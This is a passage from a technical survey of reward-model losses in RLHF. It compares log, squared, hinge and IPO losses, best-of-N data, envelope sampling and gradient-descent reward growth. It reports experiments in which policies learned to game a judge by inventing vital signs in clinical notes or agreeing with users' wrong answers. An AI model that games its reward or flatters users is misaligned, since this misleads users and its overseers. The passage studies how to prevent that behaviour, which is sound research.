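These figures assume that every label favors the same response. If labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, some of them will contradict an exaggerated gap. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the fact that the extra log loss from a wrong gap equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Overstating the gap by 5 then adds 1.81 to the loss per pair if the true gap is 0, 0.027 if it is 5, and 0.0002 if it is 10. Contradictory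 labels therefore penalize overstatement, but the penalty for the same error falls about 10,000-fold as the true gap grows from 0 to 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out more generally that errors which look minor in reward learning can grow during policy optimization.

One remedy is to weight the loss towards high rewards. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyze a squared loss that weights each example by e^(y/β), where y is its observed reward. Each error then counts in training roughly as much as it will matter for the policy, but a few high-reward examples dominate training. Lowering β can increase the policy's reward but also amplifies the learning error, so their guarantees cover only a limited range of β. That range is even smaller when the weights come from an imperfect proxy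 instead of the observed rewards. They also find that β must not be too low early in training, before the network has learned which features matter. Their proofs assume a small network trained on numerical ratings and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction in the input, so they don't apply directly to preference pairs.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an economic argument against building priorities into a loss. Weighting some errors more heavily also changes which distinctions a predictor learns, and information lost in training can't be recovered afterwards. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training for accurate probabilities and applying priorities later is at least as good as building them into the loss. The proof assumes that whoever uses the probabilities makes the best possible decision with them.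 Policy optimization doesn't meet this assumption, because it treats every reward as accurate, including those based on almost no data.

### Errors on responses that the data rarely contain

Training tolerates errors at the top partly because of the flat slope and partly because the loss is an average over the pairs that developers collected. If the reference model writes a type of response once in 10,000 samples, as before, about 8 of 40,000 pairs sampled from that model will contain it. If people always reject it and the reward model scores it 5 points too high, each of those pairs has a log loss of 5.007, but together they add only 0.001 to the average. At β = 0.5, the same error raises the response's share of the policy's output to 69%. If the type is a hundred times rarer, there is a 92% chance that no pair contains it, in which case the loss does not directly limit its score. *From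 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of comparisons determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of such an error. A long answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning scored higher than 99.8% of the responses, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. A separate measure of unfamiliarity flagged it as unlike the training data, probably because of its format.

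The reference model also rarely produces very good responses. Developers can take them from a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on them may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing.

Collecting more pairs from the reference model may not be enough either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited data, the parameters that minimize the log loss on the reference model's responses generally differ from those that minimize it on the policy's. (This requires that no setting of the parameters fits human preferences exactly, which is realistic.) Their solution keeps the log loss but multiplies each pair's contribution by

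π(chosen) · π(rejected) / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)].

If the policy now writes both responses ten times as often as the reference model did, the pair gets 100 times the weight. The reward model is retrained with these weights at several points during policy training, using no new labels. The paper reports better results than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks. Large weights make the estimate noisier, and weighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks.

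### Preference data from best-of-N sampling

Developers can also change which pairs they collect. A common method is to sample N responses, mark the best as chosen, and mark either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model trained with the log loss learns from such pairs.

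They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) had shown that a Bradley–Terry reward then fits the data exactly. That reward is the logarithm of how often a response appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. Let F be the fraction of the sampling model's responses that are no better than a given response. If every individual response is rare, the reward is approximately

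- (N − 1) · ln F, plus a constant, when the rejected response is a random draw
- (N − 1) · ln(F/(1 − F)), plus a constant, when it is the worst of N.

Both rewards rank all responses correctly, but they space them very differently. These are the resulting gaps for N = 4.

| Responses compared | Rejected at random | Rejected as worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50th and 90th percentile | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 90th and 99th percentile | 0.29 | 7.19 |
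| 99th and 99.9th percentile | 0.03 | 6.93 |

With N = 16, every gap is five times as large. Rejecting a random response gives a reward with a maximum, so the top responses have nearly equal scores. Rejecting the worst response gives a reward with no maximum and an exponential tail, roughly e^(−t/(N−1)). By the earlier argument about tails, the normalizing total Z would then be finite only for β above N − 1. A real model has finitely many responses, so its Z is finite, but the choice of rejected response alone can still make the top rewards bunch together or spread far apart under the same loss.

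In practice, both responses come from the same N samples, so the chosen one is always truly better and the log loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. Pukdee and colleagues therefore assume that the model's rewards are bounded. Under that assumption, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified version as N grows. The error is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and it shrinks exponentially in N when the rejected response is the worst sample.

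The gaps grow in proportion to N, so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse a pair when N is large. But the comparisons also become less varied, because nearly all of them involve the few best responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can agree on the training pairs while disagreeing on the test pairs. Connectivity can fall exponentially as N grows. Their lower bound on accuracy subtracts an error term proportional to 1/(N² · connectivity), which shrinks as the dataset grows. They conclude that a large N suits small datasets and a small N suits large ones.

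On synthetic data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and responses from Llama 3.1 8B, small N never overtook large N, although 8,192 pairs at N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at N = 16. The larger dataset needed four times as many labels but half as many generated responses.

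Accuracy also depended on how often the sampled responses came from different quality ranges. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. More high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

This does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' advice to concentrate on very good responses, because the two groups measured different things. Pukdee and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed test pairs, such as harmful against acceptable answers, and left open the effect on policy optimization. Accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict the results of policy optimization. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against successive versions of one judge, the version most accurate on fixed pairs was not necessarily the best one to train against.

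### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses experts should label if they can label only a few. A cheap judge, such as a language model, already scores everything. The developer uses the expert labels to correct the judge and then optimizes a policy against the corrected score. The paper compares that policy with the one that optimizing the true reward would have produced, and proves that

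shortfall in penalized true reward ≤ C · V / (2β).

Here V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution the labeled responses came from. C is a coverage factor, the largest ratio between a response's probability under an optimized policy and its probability of being selected for labeling. The optimized policies are the optima for the corrected score, the true reward and every mixture of the two. If one of these policies writes a response 69% of the time and the labeled responses come from a reference model that writes it once in 10,000, C is at least 6,900.

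Envelope sampling minimizes the worst case of C. It assumes the true reward lies within some distance of the judge's score. For each response, it takes the highest probability an optimized policy could assign under any reward within that distance, then rescales these values to sum to 1. In practice, the developer can sample from a policy optimized against the current judge and discard some samples, keeping the less probable ones more often.

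The paper also considers a case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. The bad outputs have a combined probability of ε under the reference model. Finding all the errors takes on the order of (K/ε) · ln K labels when sampling from the reference model, and on the order of K · ln K with envelope sampling. No sampling method can do fundamentally better than envelope sampling.

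In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labeled only eight notes. Another model used these labeled notes to rewrite the judge's rubric.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
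|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from reference samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, though the quality rating barely rose. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because there were only eight labeled notes per rubric and three random seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference in quality, 0.049 to 0.150, excludes zero.

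A second experiment used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's own samples, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after the same number of labels on envelope samples. Labeling all 116 question–answer combinations took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary draws.

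These results depend on the judge being reasonably close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers usually can't verify. The experts rated single responses, so neither experiment involved training a reward model on preference pairs.

### Coverage or the loss?

The clinical and trivia experiments support the view that missing data, more than the loss, causes reward hacking, since choosing better examples to label largely fixed it. Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit that no choice of loss can overcome. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by no more than

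s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the best relevant response among those. With p = 0.001, raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 lifts the limit set by the data from 2.9 to 3.6 standard deviations. In the proof, the policy can use the comparisons directly, so a better loss could not raise the limit. But the independence assumption is severe, because real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, and the loss can affect how well they do it.

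Good coverage also requires comparing responses with close rivals, not just including each one somewhere in the data. Suppose A and B are equally good and both always beat a poor response, D. If the dataset compares each of them only with D, a reward model can score A at 15, B at 10 and D at 0, and correcting A to 10 would change the log loss on the A-D pair by less than 0.0001. If people also compare A with B and split evenly, the same five-point error falls on the steep part of the log loss instead of the flat part, and raises the average loss on those comparisons by 1.81.

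The squared loss would have brought the scores of A and B together without the extra comparison, because it gives both the same target gap over D. But it would do that even if A were much better than B. Coverage therefore looks like the more basic problem, while the loss determines the scores that the comparisons leave open. None of these experiments varied both coverage and the loss, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

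## What reward each loss aims at when annotators nearly agree

With better coverage, we would know which response in each pair people prefer, but not how far apart the two scores should be. Even with unlimited labels, annotators would still disagree about many pairs, and each loss converts the same split of opinion into a different reward gap. The losses differ most when annotators nearly agree, as they often do when one response is far better than the other.

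### The gap that minimizes each loss

Let p be the fraction of annotators who prefer the first of two responses, and let z be the first response's reward minus the second's. If f is the loss, a label for the first response costs f(z) and a label for the second costs f(−z). The average loss is therefore

p · f(z) + (1 − p) · f(−z).

For the log loss, the slope of this average is zero when p/(1 + e^z) = (1 − p)/(1 + e^(−z)). This simplifies to e^z = p/(1 − p), so the best gap is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For the squared loss, the targets are +1 and −1, and the best gap is their mean, 2p − 1.

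The average hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)z for gaps between −1 and 1. If p is above one half, this falls in a straight line until z reaches 1, and beyond that point the average rises again. Majorities of 51% and 99.9% therefore give the same gap, so the hinge loss keeps only the sign of the preference. (If annotators are unanimous, every gap of 1 or more is equally good.)

Developers can also keep maximum likelihood but change the link function. The probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which gives the loss −ln Φ(z) and the gap Φ⁻¹(p). A Cauchy link uses the cumulative Cauchy distribution instead, which has much heavier tails.

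| Loss or link | Best gap | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (logistic link) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| Exponential loss | ½ · ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Probit link | Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Cauchy link | tan(π(p − ½)) | 3.08 | 31.8 | 318 |
| Squared loss | 2p − 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Hinge loss | 1 if p > ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows use different units, so the 2.20 for the log loss and the 1.28 for probit can't be compared directly. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a developer who tunes β will cancel the difference in scale. Under a fixed KL budget, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the policy unchanged, as Kallus (2025) notes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*.

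The important comparison is how much the gap grows along each row. Between 90% and 99.9% agreement, it grows by a factor of 3.1 for the log loss, 2.4 for probit, 103 for Cauchy and only 1.25 for the squared loss. The exponential loss gives exactly half the log loss's gap at every p. The two losses are therefore interchangeable for any one pair, given unlimited data and a tuned β, even though the exponential loss penalizes misordered pairs far more heavily.

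For most of these losses, you can work out from the reward gap what share of annotators agreed. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) lists the squared, log and exponential losses among those that estimate the underlying probability, and notes that the hinge loss is not one of them.

Limiting the penalty for an error doesn't necessarily limit the reward gap that minimizes the average loss. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, but its average, p − (2p − 1) · σ(z), keeps falling as z grows, even with a 51% majority, so the best gap is infinite. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², which Tang and colleagues include in their family, also never exceeds 1. It is the squared error of the predicted probability σ(z), which *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) gives as an example of a loss for estimating probabilities. Its average is lowest when σ(z) = p, so it has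 the same target gap as the log loss, which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

With many responses, one score per response has to fit all the gaps at once. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the minimum of the log loss satisfies, for each response i,

sum over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = sum over j of p_ij,

where p_ij is the fraction who prefer i to j. The predicted number of wins for each response equals its actual number. Since the left side rises with r_i, the response with the higher average win rate always gets the higher reward. The squared loss produces the same ranking, because, as Tang and colleagues note, its best reward is the average win rate plus a constant (doubled, when the targets are ±1). Under these conditions, the choice between the two losses changes only the spacing of the rewards.

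### From the link function to the tail

The spacing determines how quickly high rewards become rare, and a short derivation shows how. It rests on three assumptions:

- Annotators compare every response with the same fixed rival, and there are unlimited labels.
- The reward model fits the resulting win rates exactly.
- Across responses from the reference model, the win rate q against that rival is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

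Let F be the link function, and set the rival's reward to zero. A response with win rate q then has reward r = F⁻¹(q), so r exceeds t exactly when q exceeds F(t). Because q is uniform,

P(r > t) = 1 − F(t).

The rewards therefore follow the distribution that has the link as its cumulative distribution function. The squared loss corresponds to a linear link, F(z) = (1 + z)/2.

| Link | Distribution of rewards | Chance of a reward above t, for large t | When Z is finite |
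|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | logistic | about e^(−t) | only for β above 1 |
| Probit | normal | falls about as fast as e^(−t²/2) | every β |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | about 1/(πt) | never |
| Linear | uniform from −1 to 1 | zero above 1 | every β |

For the logistic link, e^r equals q/(1 − q), so the normalizing total is

Z = ∫ (q/(1 − q))^(1/β) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

Near q = 1, the integrand grows like (1 − q)^(−1/β), so its integral is finite only if β is above 1. The integral is then (π/β)/sin(π/β), which is 1.57 at β = 2 and 10.1 at β = 1.1, and grows without limit as β approaches 1. The exponential tail e^(−t) has the same threshold. So the standard link gives a tail that is only just light by the definition of Kwa and colleagues.

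Whether Z is finite depends heavily on the third assumption. If the chance of a win rate above 1 − ε is ε² instead of ε, the tail becomes e^(−2t) and the threshold falls to β = ½. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, win rates cannot exceed 95%, so rewards cannot exceed ln 19 (about 2.94) and Z is finite for every β.

The spacing still affects the policy when Z is finite, as it always is for a real model. Under the same assumptions, the policy reaches a KL divergence of 0.55 nats at β = 2 when optimizing the log loss's reward, and at β = 0.45 when optimizing the squared loss's reward.

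| Policy at 0.55 nats | Average win rate | Share from the top 1% of responses | Share from the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss reward | 75% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Squared loss reward | 78.5% | 4.4% | 0.04% |

Compared with the policy trained on the squared loss's reward, the policy trained on the log loss's reward puts about 30 times as much probability on the top one in 10,000 responses, where errors do the most damage. It also has a lower average win rate, because the squared loss's reward is the win rate and the optimal policy maximizes average reward for a given divergence. If the log-odds were the true measure of quality, the log loss's policy would do better by that measure.

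Whether the log loss or the squared loss measures quality better depends on what near-unanimity means. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo. Almost everyone will prefer the clean one, and the log loss will assign a large reward gap to a trivial difference. But if annotators differ in what they value, 99.9% agreement may reflect a real advantage that 99% does not, and the squared loss assigns nearly the same reward gap to both.

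### When two links fit the same preferences

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that preferences alone may not determine the reward. In its example with three outcomes, annotators prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link with a slope of 1 up to a reward gap of 0.3, and 0.516 after that, also fits them, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

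Now suppose action a leads to the first outcome 61% of the time and to the third 39% of the time, while action b always leads to the second. With the logistic rewards, a is worth −0.024 on average and b is worth 0, so b is better. With the other rewards, a is worth 0.005, so a is better. (The paper prints the 61% and 39% the other way round, in which case both rewards favor b.)

The two rewards conflict here only when a leads to the first outcome between 60% and 62.1% of the time, but the disagreement becomes much wider when annotators are unanimous. In a second example from Wang, Liu and Jin, everyone prefers the first outcome to the second and the second to the third. If the link is a step function that depends only on which reward is higher, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than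 the middle one under the first set of rewards and better under the second. A language model's policy is also a gamble over responses, so the best policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

Three outcomes provide only three probabilities, too few to tell the links apart. Kallus proves that a rich enough set of comparisons determines the reward up to its unit and zero point, without assuming any link. The proof uses the fact that the gap from the first outcome to the third equals the gap from first to second plus the gap from second to third. If a different reward fitted the same preferences, some increasing function m would convert its gaps into the true ones, and m would have to satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), which is only possible if m(u) is a constant multiple of u. The theorem requires bounded gaps and comparisons that cover a continuous range of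 them.

Different links can make very similar predictions. Suppose a fourth response loses to the first 60–40 and beats the second 60–40. The logistic link then predicts that the first beats the second 69.2% of the time, while the other link predicts 70%. That difference would equal two standard errors only after about 14,000 labels on that pair, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly.

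Kallus compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with methods that learn the policy without assuming a particular link. DPO applies the log loss to the policy itself by replacing z with β times the change in log-odds. In a simulation with ten possible actions, 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 repetitions, all the methods did well when the true link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link moved away from that shape, while a method that estimated the link by regression had the highest reward throughout. A test on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave similar results, but it had only four runs, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively.

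Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the size of the gap. Their method makes a small random change to the policy's weights, samples behavior from both versions, and collects annotators' votes on which is better. It then moves the weights towards the version with more votes. In simulations with two robots, when they switched the simulated annotators from a logistic link to a linear one, the final return of their method fell by 3% and 2%, while that of a similar method that assumed a logistic link fell by 22% and 8%.

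They also tested a conventional reward model with reinforcement learning, but it performed badly under both links, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much a wrong link harms a reward model. Votes are also limited because the version that wins more comparisons may not have the higher average reward, as in the unanimous example. Zhang and Ying bound this error and show that it shrinks when annotators judge larger batches of behavior.

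### Certain preferences and infinite rewards

The best-known argument against the log loss starts from its unlimited target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reason as follows:

1. Annotators always prefer response y to response y′, so p = 1.
2. No finite gap gives a Bradley–Terry probability of 1, so the reward gap must be infinite.
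3. The optimal policy's odds of writing y′ instead of y are the reference model's odds times e^(−z/β). If z is infinite, these odds are zero for every β, so the KL penalty has no effect on them.

Tang and colleagues object to the first premise, arguing that real preferences are almost never deterministic. But the labels in a dataset often are. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator's label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be worse with finite data.

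The second premise holds only if the model can fit each pair separately. A reward model usually can't, because responses share features, so contradictory labels on similar pairs limit the reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that rewards stay finite in practice, partly because developers regularize reward models, and suggest that this may make standard RLHF more robust than DPO. Their argument therefore applies most directly to DPO. How far gradient descent moves a real reward model towards the infinite target is a separate question.

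*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO in the extreme case where every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. A larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the limit.

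### Deriving the IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with something bounded. Their general objective is to maximize

average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of rivals μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, which is standard RLHF. If Ψ(p) = p, the first term is the policy's average win rate against μ. They call this version identity preference optimization (IPO).

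In IPO, the reward of a response is its average win rate w(y), which lies between 0 and 1. Let h be the change in the log-odds of y against y′ relative to the reference model. By the formula for the optimal policy,

h = (w(y) − w(y′))/β.

The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

The remaining problem is that a dataset contains labels rather than win rates. Suppose I is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and we minimize the average of (h − I/β)². For an individual pair, the average label is not the difference in win rates. But h is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, so the labels affect each number only through that response's average label over all its rivals, which is its win rate. If y and y′ are drawn independently from μ, the same h therefore minimizes the loss as if the win rates were known.

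Each labeled pair counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, it contributes (h − 1/β)², and with the loser first, h². Their sum is 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

Since z = βh, this is the squared loss with a target gap of ½ instead of 1. The next table shows how often the optimal policy writes the preferred response when there are only two responses and the reference model and μ both give each one probability ½.

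| Annotators who prefer it | Log loss, β = 1 | Log loss, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 55% | 60% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 67% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

The third premise is thus true only in the limit of complete agreement, where β no longer affects the log loss's policy. At 99.9% agreement, raising β from 1 to 10 still lowers that policy's probability of choosing the preferred response from 99.9% to 67%. IPO's target gap is nearly the same at 99% and 100% agreement, so β keeps its effect. A small β still allows a large change, since a gap of ½ at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

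Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three actions and one label per pair, where the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO converged to always choosing the first action for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. They also report a case with four actions in which DPO favors action A, which beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two, over action B, which beats every rival 75% of the time. That can't be the exact optimum if annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the log loss then ranks actions by average win rate, and B's is higher.

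### Objections to IPO

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which is too large for near ties and too small for clear wins. This is a serious problem when each response appears in only one pair, since a single label can't distinguish a 55% preference from a 99% one. With many overlapping comparisons, the labels average out and the reward gaps reflect win rates. *Mind the Gap* (2026) defends the fixed target, arguing that the built-in margin helps the model rank responses consistently and explains why IPO is robust.

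IPO's rewards also depend on the rivals. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence and treats the distribution of rivals as a separate input to the optimal policy, alongside the preferences and the reference model. When the rivals are weak, IPO gives the best responses nearly equal rewards. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and two good responses have true rewards of 5 and 3. Against rivals with reward 0, they win 99.3% and 95.3% of the time, so their IPO rewards differ by only 0.04. Against rivals with reward 4, they win 73% and 27% of the time, and the difference is 0.46. The log loss gives a difference of 2 in both cases.

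A more basic objection is that IPO can leave the policy underdetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that the loss has a unique minimum requires μ to include every response the reference model can write. They show how uniqueness can fail otherwise, using an example with three responses, only two of which are compared. If annotators always prefer the first to the second and β = 1, the loss fixes only the ratio of those two probabilities, at 1.65 to 1. A policy that writes the third response 99% of the time has the same minimal loss as one that never writes it.

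Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that real datasets almost always leave such gaps, so the KL penalty fails in IPO as well as in DPO. Both losses control only the ratio of the two probabilities in each pair, which stays the same when both are multiplied by the same factor. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to ordinary least squares if the log-odds are a weighted sum of features. The weights are then unique only if the pairs vary in every direction of the feature space.

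The cause is that losses like IPO shrink the squared change in log-odds only on the dataset's samples. Tang and colleagues show that reducing the KL divergence amounts to shrinking it on the policy's own samples. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the same problem in DPO to estimating the regularizer from labeled pairs alone. Tang and colleagues also observed overoptimization with both the squared loss and the log loss, so a bounded target hasn't prevented it.

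Training a separate reward model with the squared loss solves part of this problem, because the later optimization applies the KL penalty to everything the policy writes. But no loss, including the squared loss, directly limits the reward of a response that annotators never compared, so the third response in the counterexample could still get a very high reward.

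## Why finite data and gradient descent push rewards apart

When all of a pair's labels agree, the log loss keeps falling as the preferred response's reward rises further above the other's, so no finite gap minimizes it. This is always true of a pair with a single label, and most pairs have only one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a single comparison per prompt as typical of RLHF. How far the two rewards move apart in practice depends on the other pairs, the features that responses share, and how long training lasts.

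### When the log loss has a finite minimum

In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. worked out when the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit. However we divide the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Suppose group A won every comparison with group B. Raising all of A's rewards by the same amount widens every gap between the groups in the right direction without changing the gaps within them. This always lowers the loss, so no finite set of rewards minimizes it.

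Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the condition applies to each prompt separately. Two responses with one label always fail it.

Ford's condition assumes each response has its own free reward, but a reward model computes rewards from shared features. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the data are separable when some set of weights gives the preferred response in every pair the higher reward. Doubling those weights doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so again no finite weights minimize the loss. Contradictory labels on similar pairs can prevent this by making the data inseparable.

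Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear model with d features can separate 2d randomly labeled examples half the time, provided the examples are in general position. A reward model with 4,000 features could therefore often fit 8,000 random labels without changing its features. Training usually changes the features too, which makes fitting easier.

### Growth with the logarithm of time

The loss may have no finite minimum, but gradient descent approaches infinity very slowly. Take one pair with one label, and treat the gap z as the only parameter. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, the gap grows at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

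dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z).

Starting from z = 0, the solution satisfies z + e^z = 1 + t. Once e^z is much larger than z, the gap z is close to ln t.

| Time t | Log loss, one label | Log loss, 90% agreement | Squared loss, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 2.20 | 1.00 |

The gap is about 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000, and each further hundredfold increase in time adds 4.6. If 90% of people prefer the chosen response, the right gap is 2.2, so the single label has made the gap 7 points too large by time 10,000. At β = 1, that error multiplies the policy's odds of giving the chosen response over the rejected one by about 1,100.

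Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended this to whole datasets. They proved that if the features are fixed and the data are separable, the weights under the log loss grow like

w(t) ≈ ŵ · ln t,

with an error that stays bounded for almost every dataset. Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The hardest pairs end up with gaps of about ln t, and a pair with a gap of 3 under ŵ ends up with about 3 ln t.

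The growth also affects the rewards of responses that no annotator saw, because the model computes them with the same weights. On a new pair that the model orders wrongly, the loss keeps rising with ln t even if accuracy doesn't change. This is one reason a reward model's test loss can get worse while its test accuracy doesn't fall.

Growth that multiplies every reward by the same factor is harmless because tuning β cancels it. But tuning β can't correct uneven growth, where the reward gap for a pair with a single label, decided by chance, grows larger than the gap for a pair whose conflicting labels have already stopped its growth.

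### A response that annotators compared once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) builds its argument on a case where three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The first response has a 27% chance of losing that single comparison. If it loses, minimizing the log loss gives the third response an infinitely higher reward than the first, and a policy optimized on those rewards always produces the third.

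This example gives a lower bound. Suppose each of n comparisons, for any n above 500, is between the first and third responses with probability 1/n, and between the first and second otherwise. Then, with probability at least 0.09, fully minimizing the log loss gives a reward model whose expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The third response appears in exactly one comparison about 37% of the time, and it wins that comparison about 27% of the time, which gives a probability of about 10%. With the same minimum probability, the policy that maximizes the learned reward has a true reward of 0, although the best available is 1.

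A different loss would only partly help here. The squared loss with targets of ±1 still ranks the third response first because of the wrong label in its only comparison, but the lead is 1 instead of infinity, which allows the KL penalty to limit the damage. If the reference model writes the three responses equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the third response 63% of the time and the first 23%. That is still worse than no optimization, which gives the first response 33%.

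Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the log loss's weakness on unevenly covered data the root cause of overoptimization. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward fell even though the labels always matched the gold model's ranking. Unlucky labels can't explain that result, although having a single label per comparison would still have pushed the reward gaps too wide. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that bias may contribute as well as random variation.

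### What early stopping and weight decay already do

Developers rarely train a reward model to convergence. OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that test loss could rise after one epoch (one pass through the data), and training for a single epoch is now common. Zhu and colleagues show why stopping early helps in their setting. If all rewards start equal, after one gradient step each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, when the third response wins its only comparison, the typical scores are in the ratio 461 to −462 to 1. The first response still scores highest, though the third would overtake it with more training.

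A single gradient step favors responses that annotators compared often. A response that won 60 of 100 comparisons has 20 more wins than losses, so it gets a higher reward than one that won all 10 of its comparisons. Early stopping therefore keeps rarely compared bad responses from getting high rewards through lucky labels, but it also limits the rewards of rarely compared excellent ones.

Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero during training. As *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) explains, it amounts to adding a squared penalty on the weights, or to assuming in advance that they follow a normal distribution around zero. Such a penalty always creates a finite minimum, because it grows without limit while the log loss can't fall below zero. For one pair with one label and a penalty of (c/2)z² on the gap, the minimum satisfies

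z · (1 + e^z) = 1/c.

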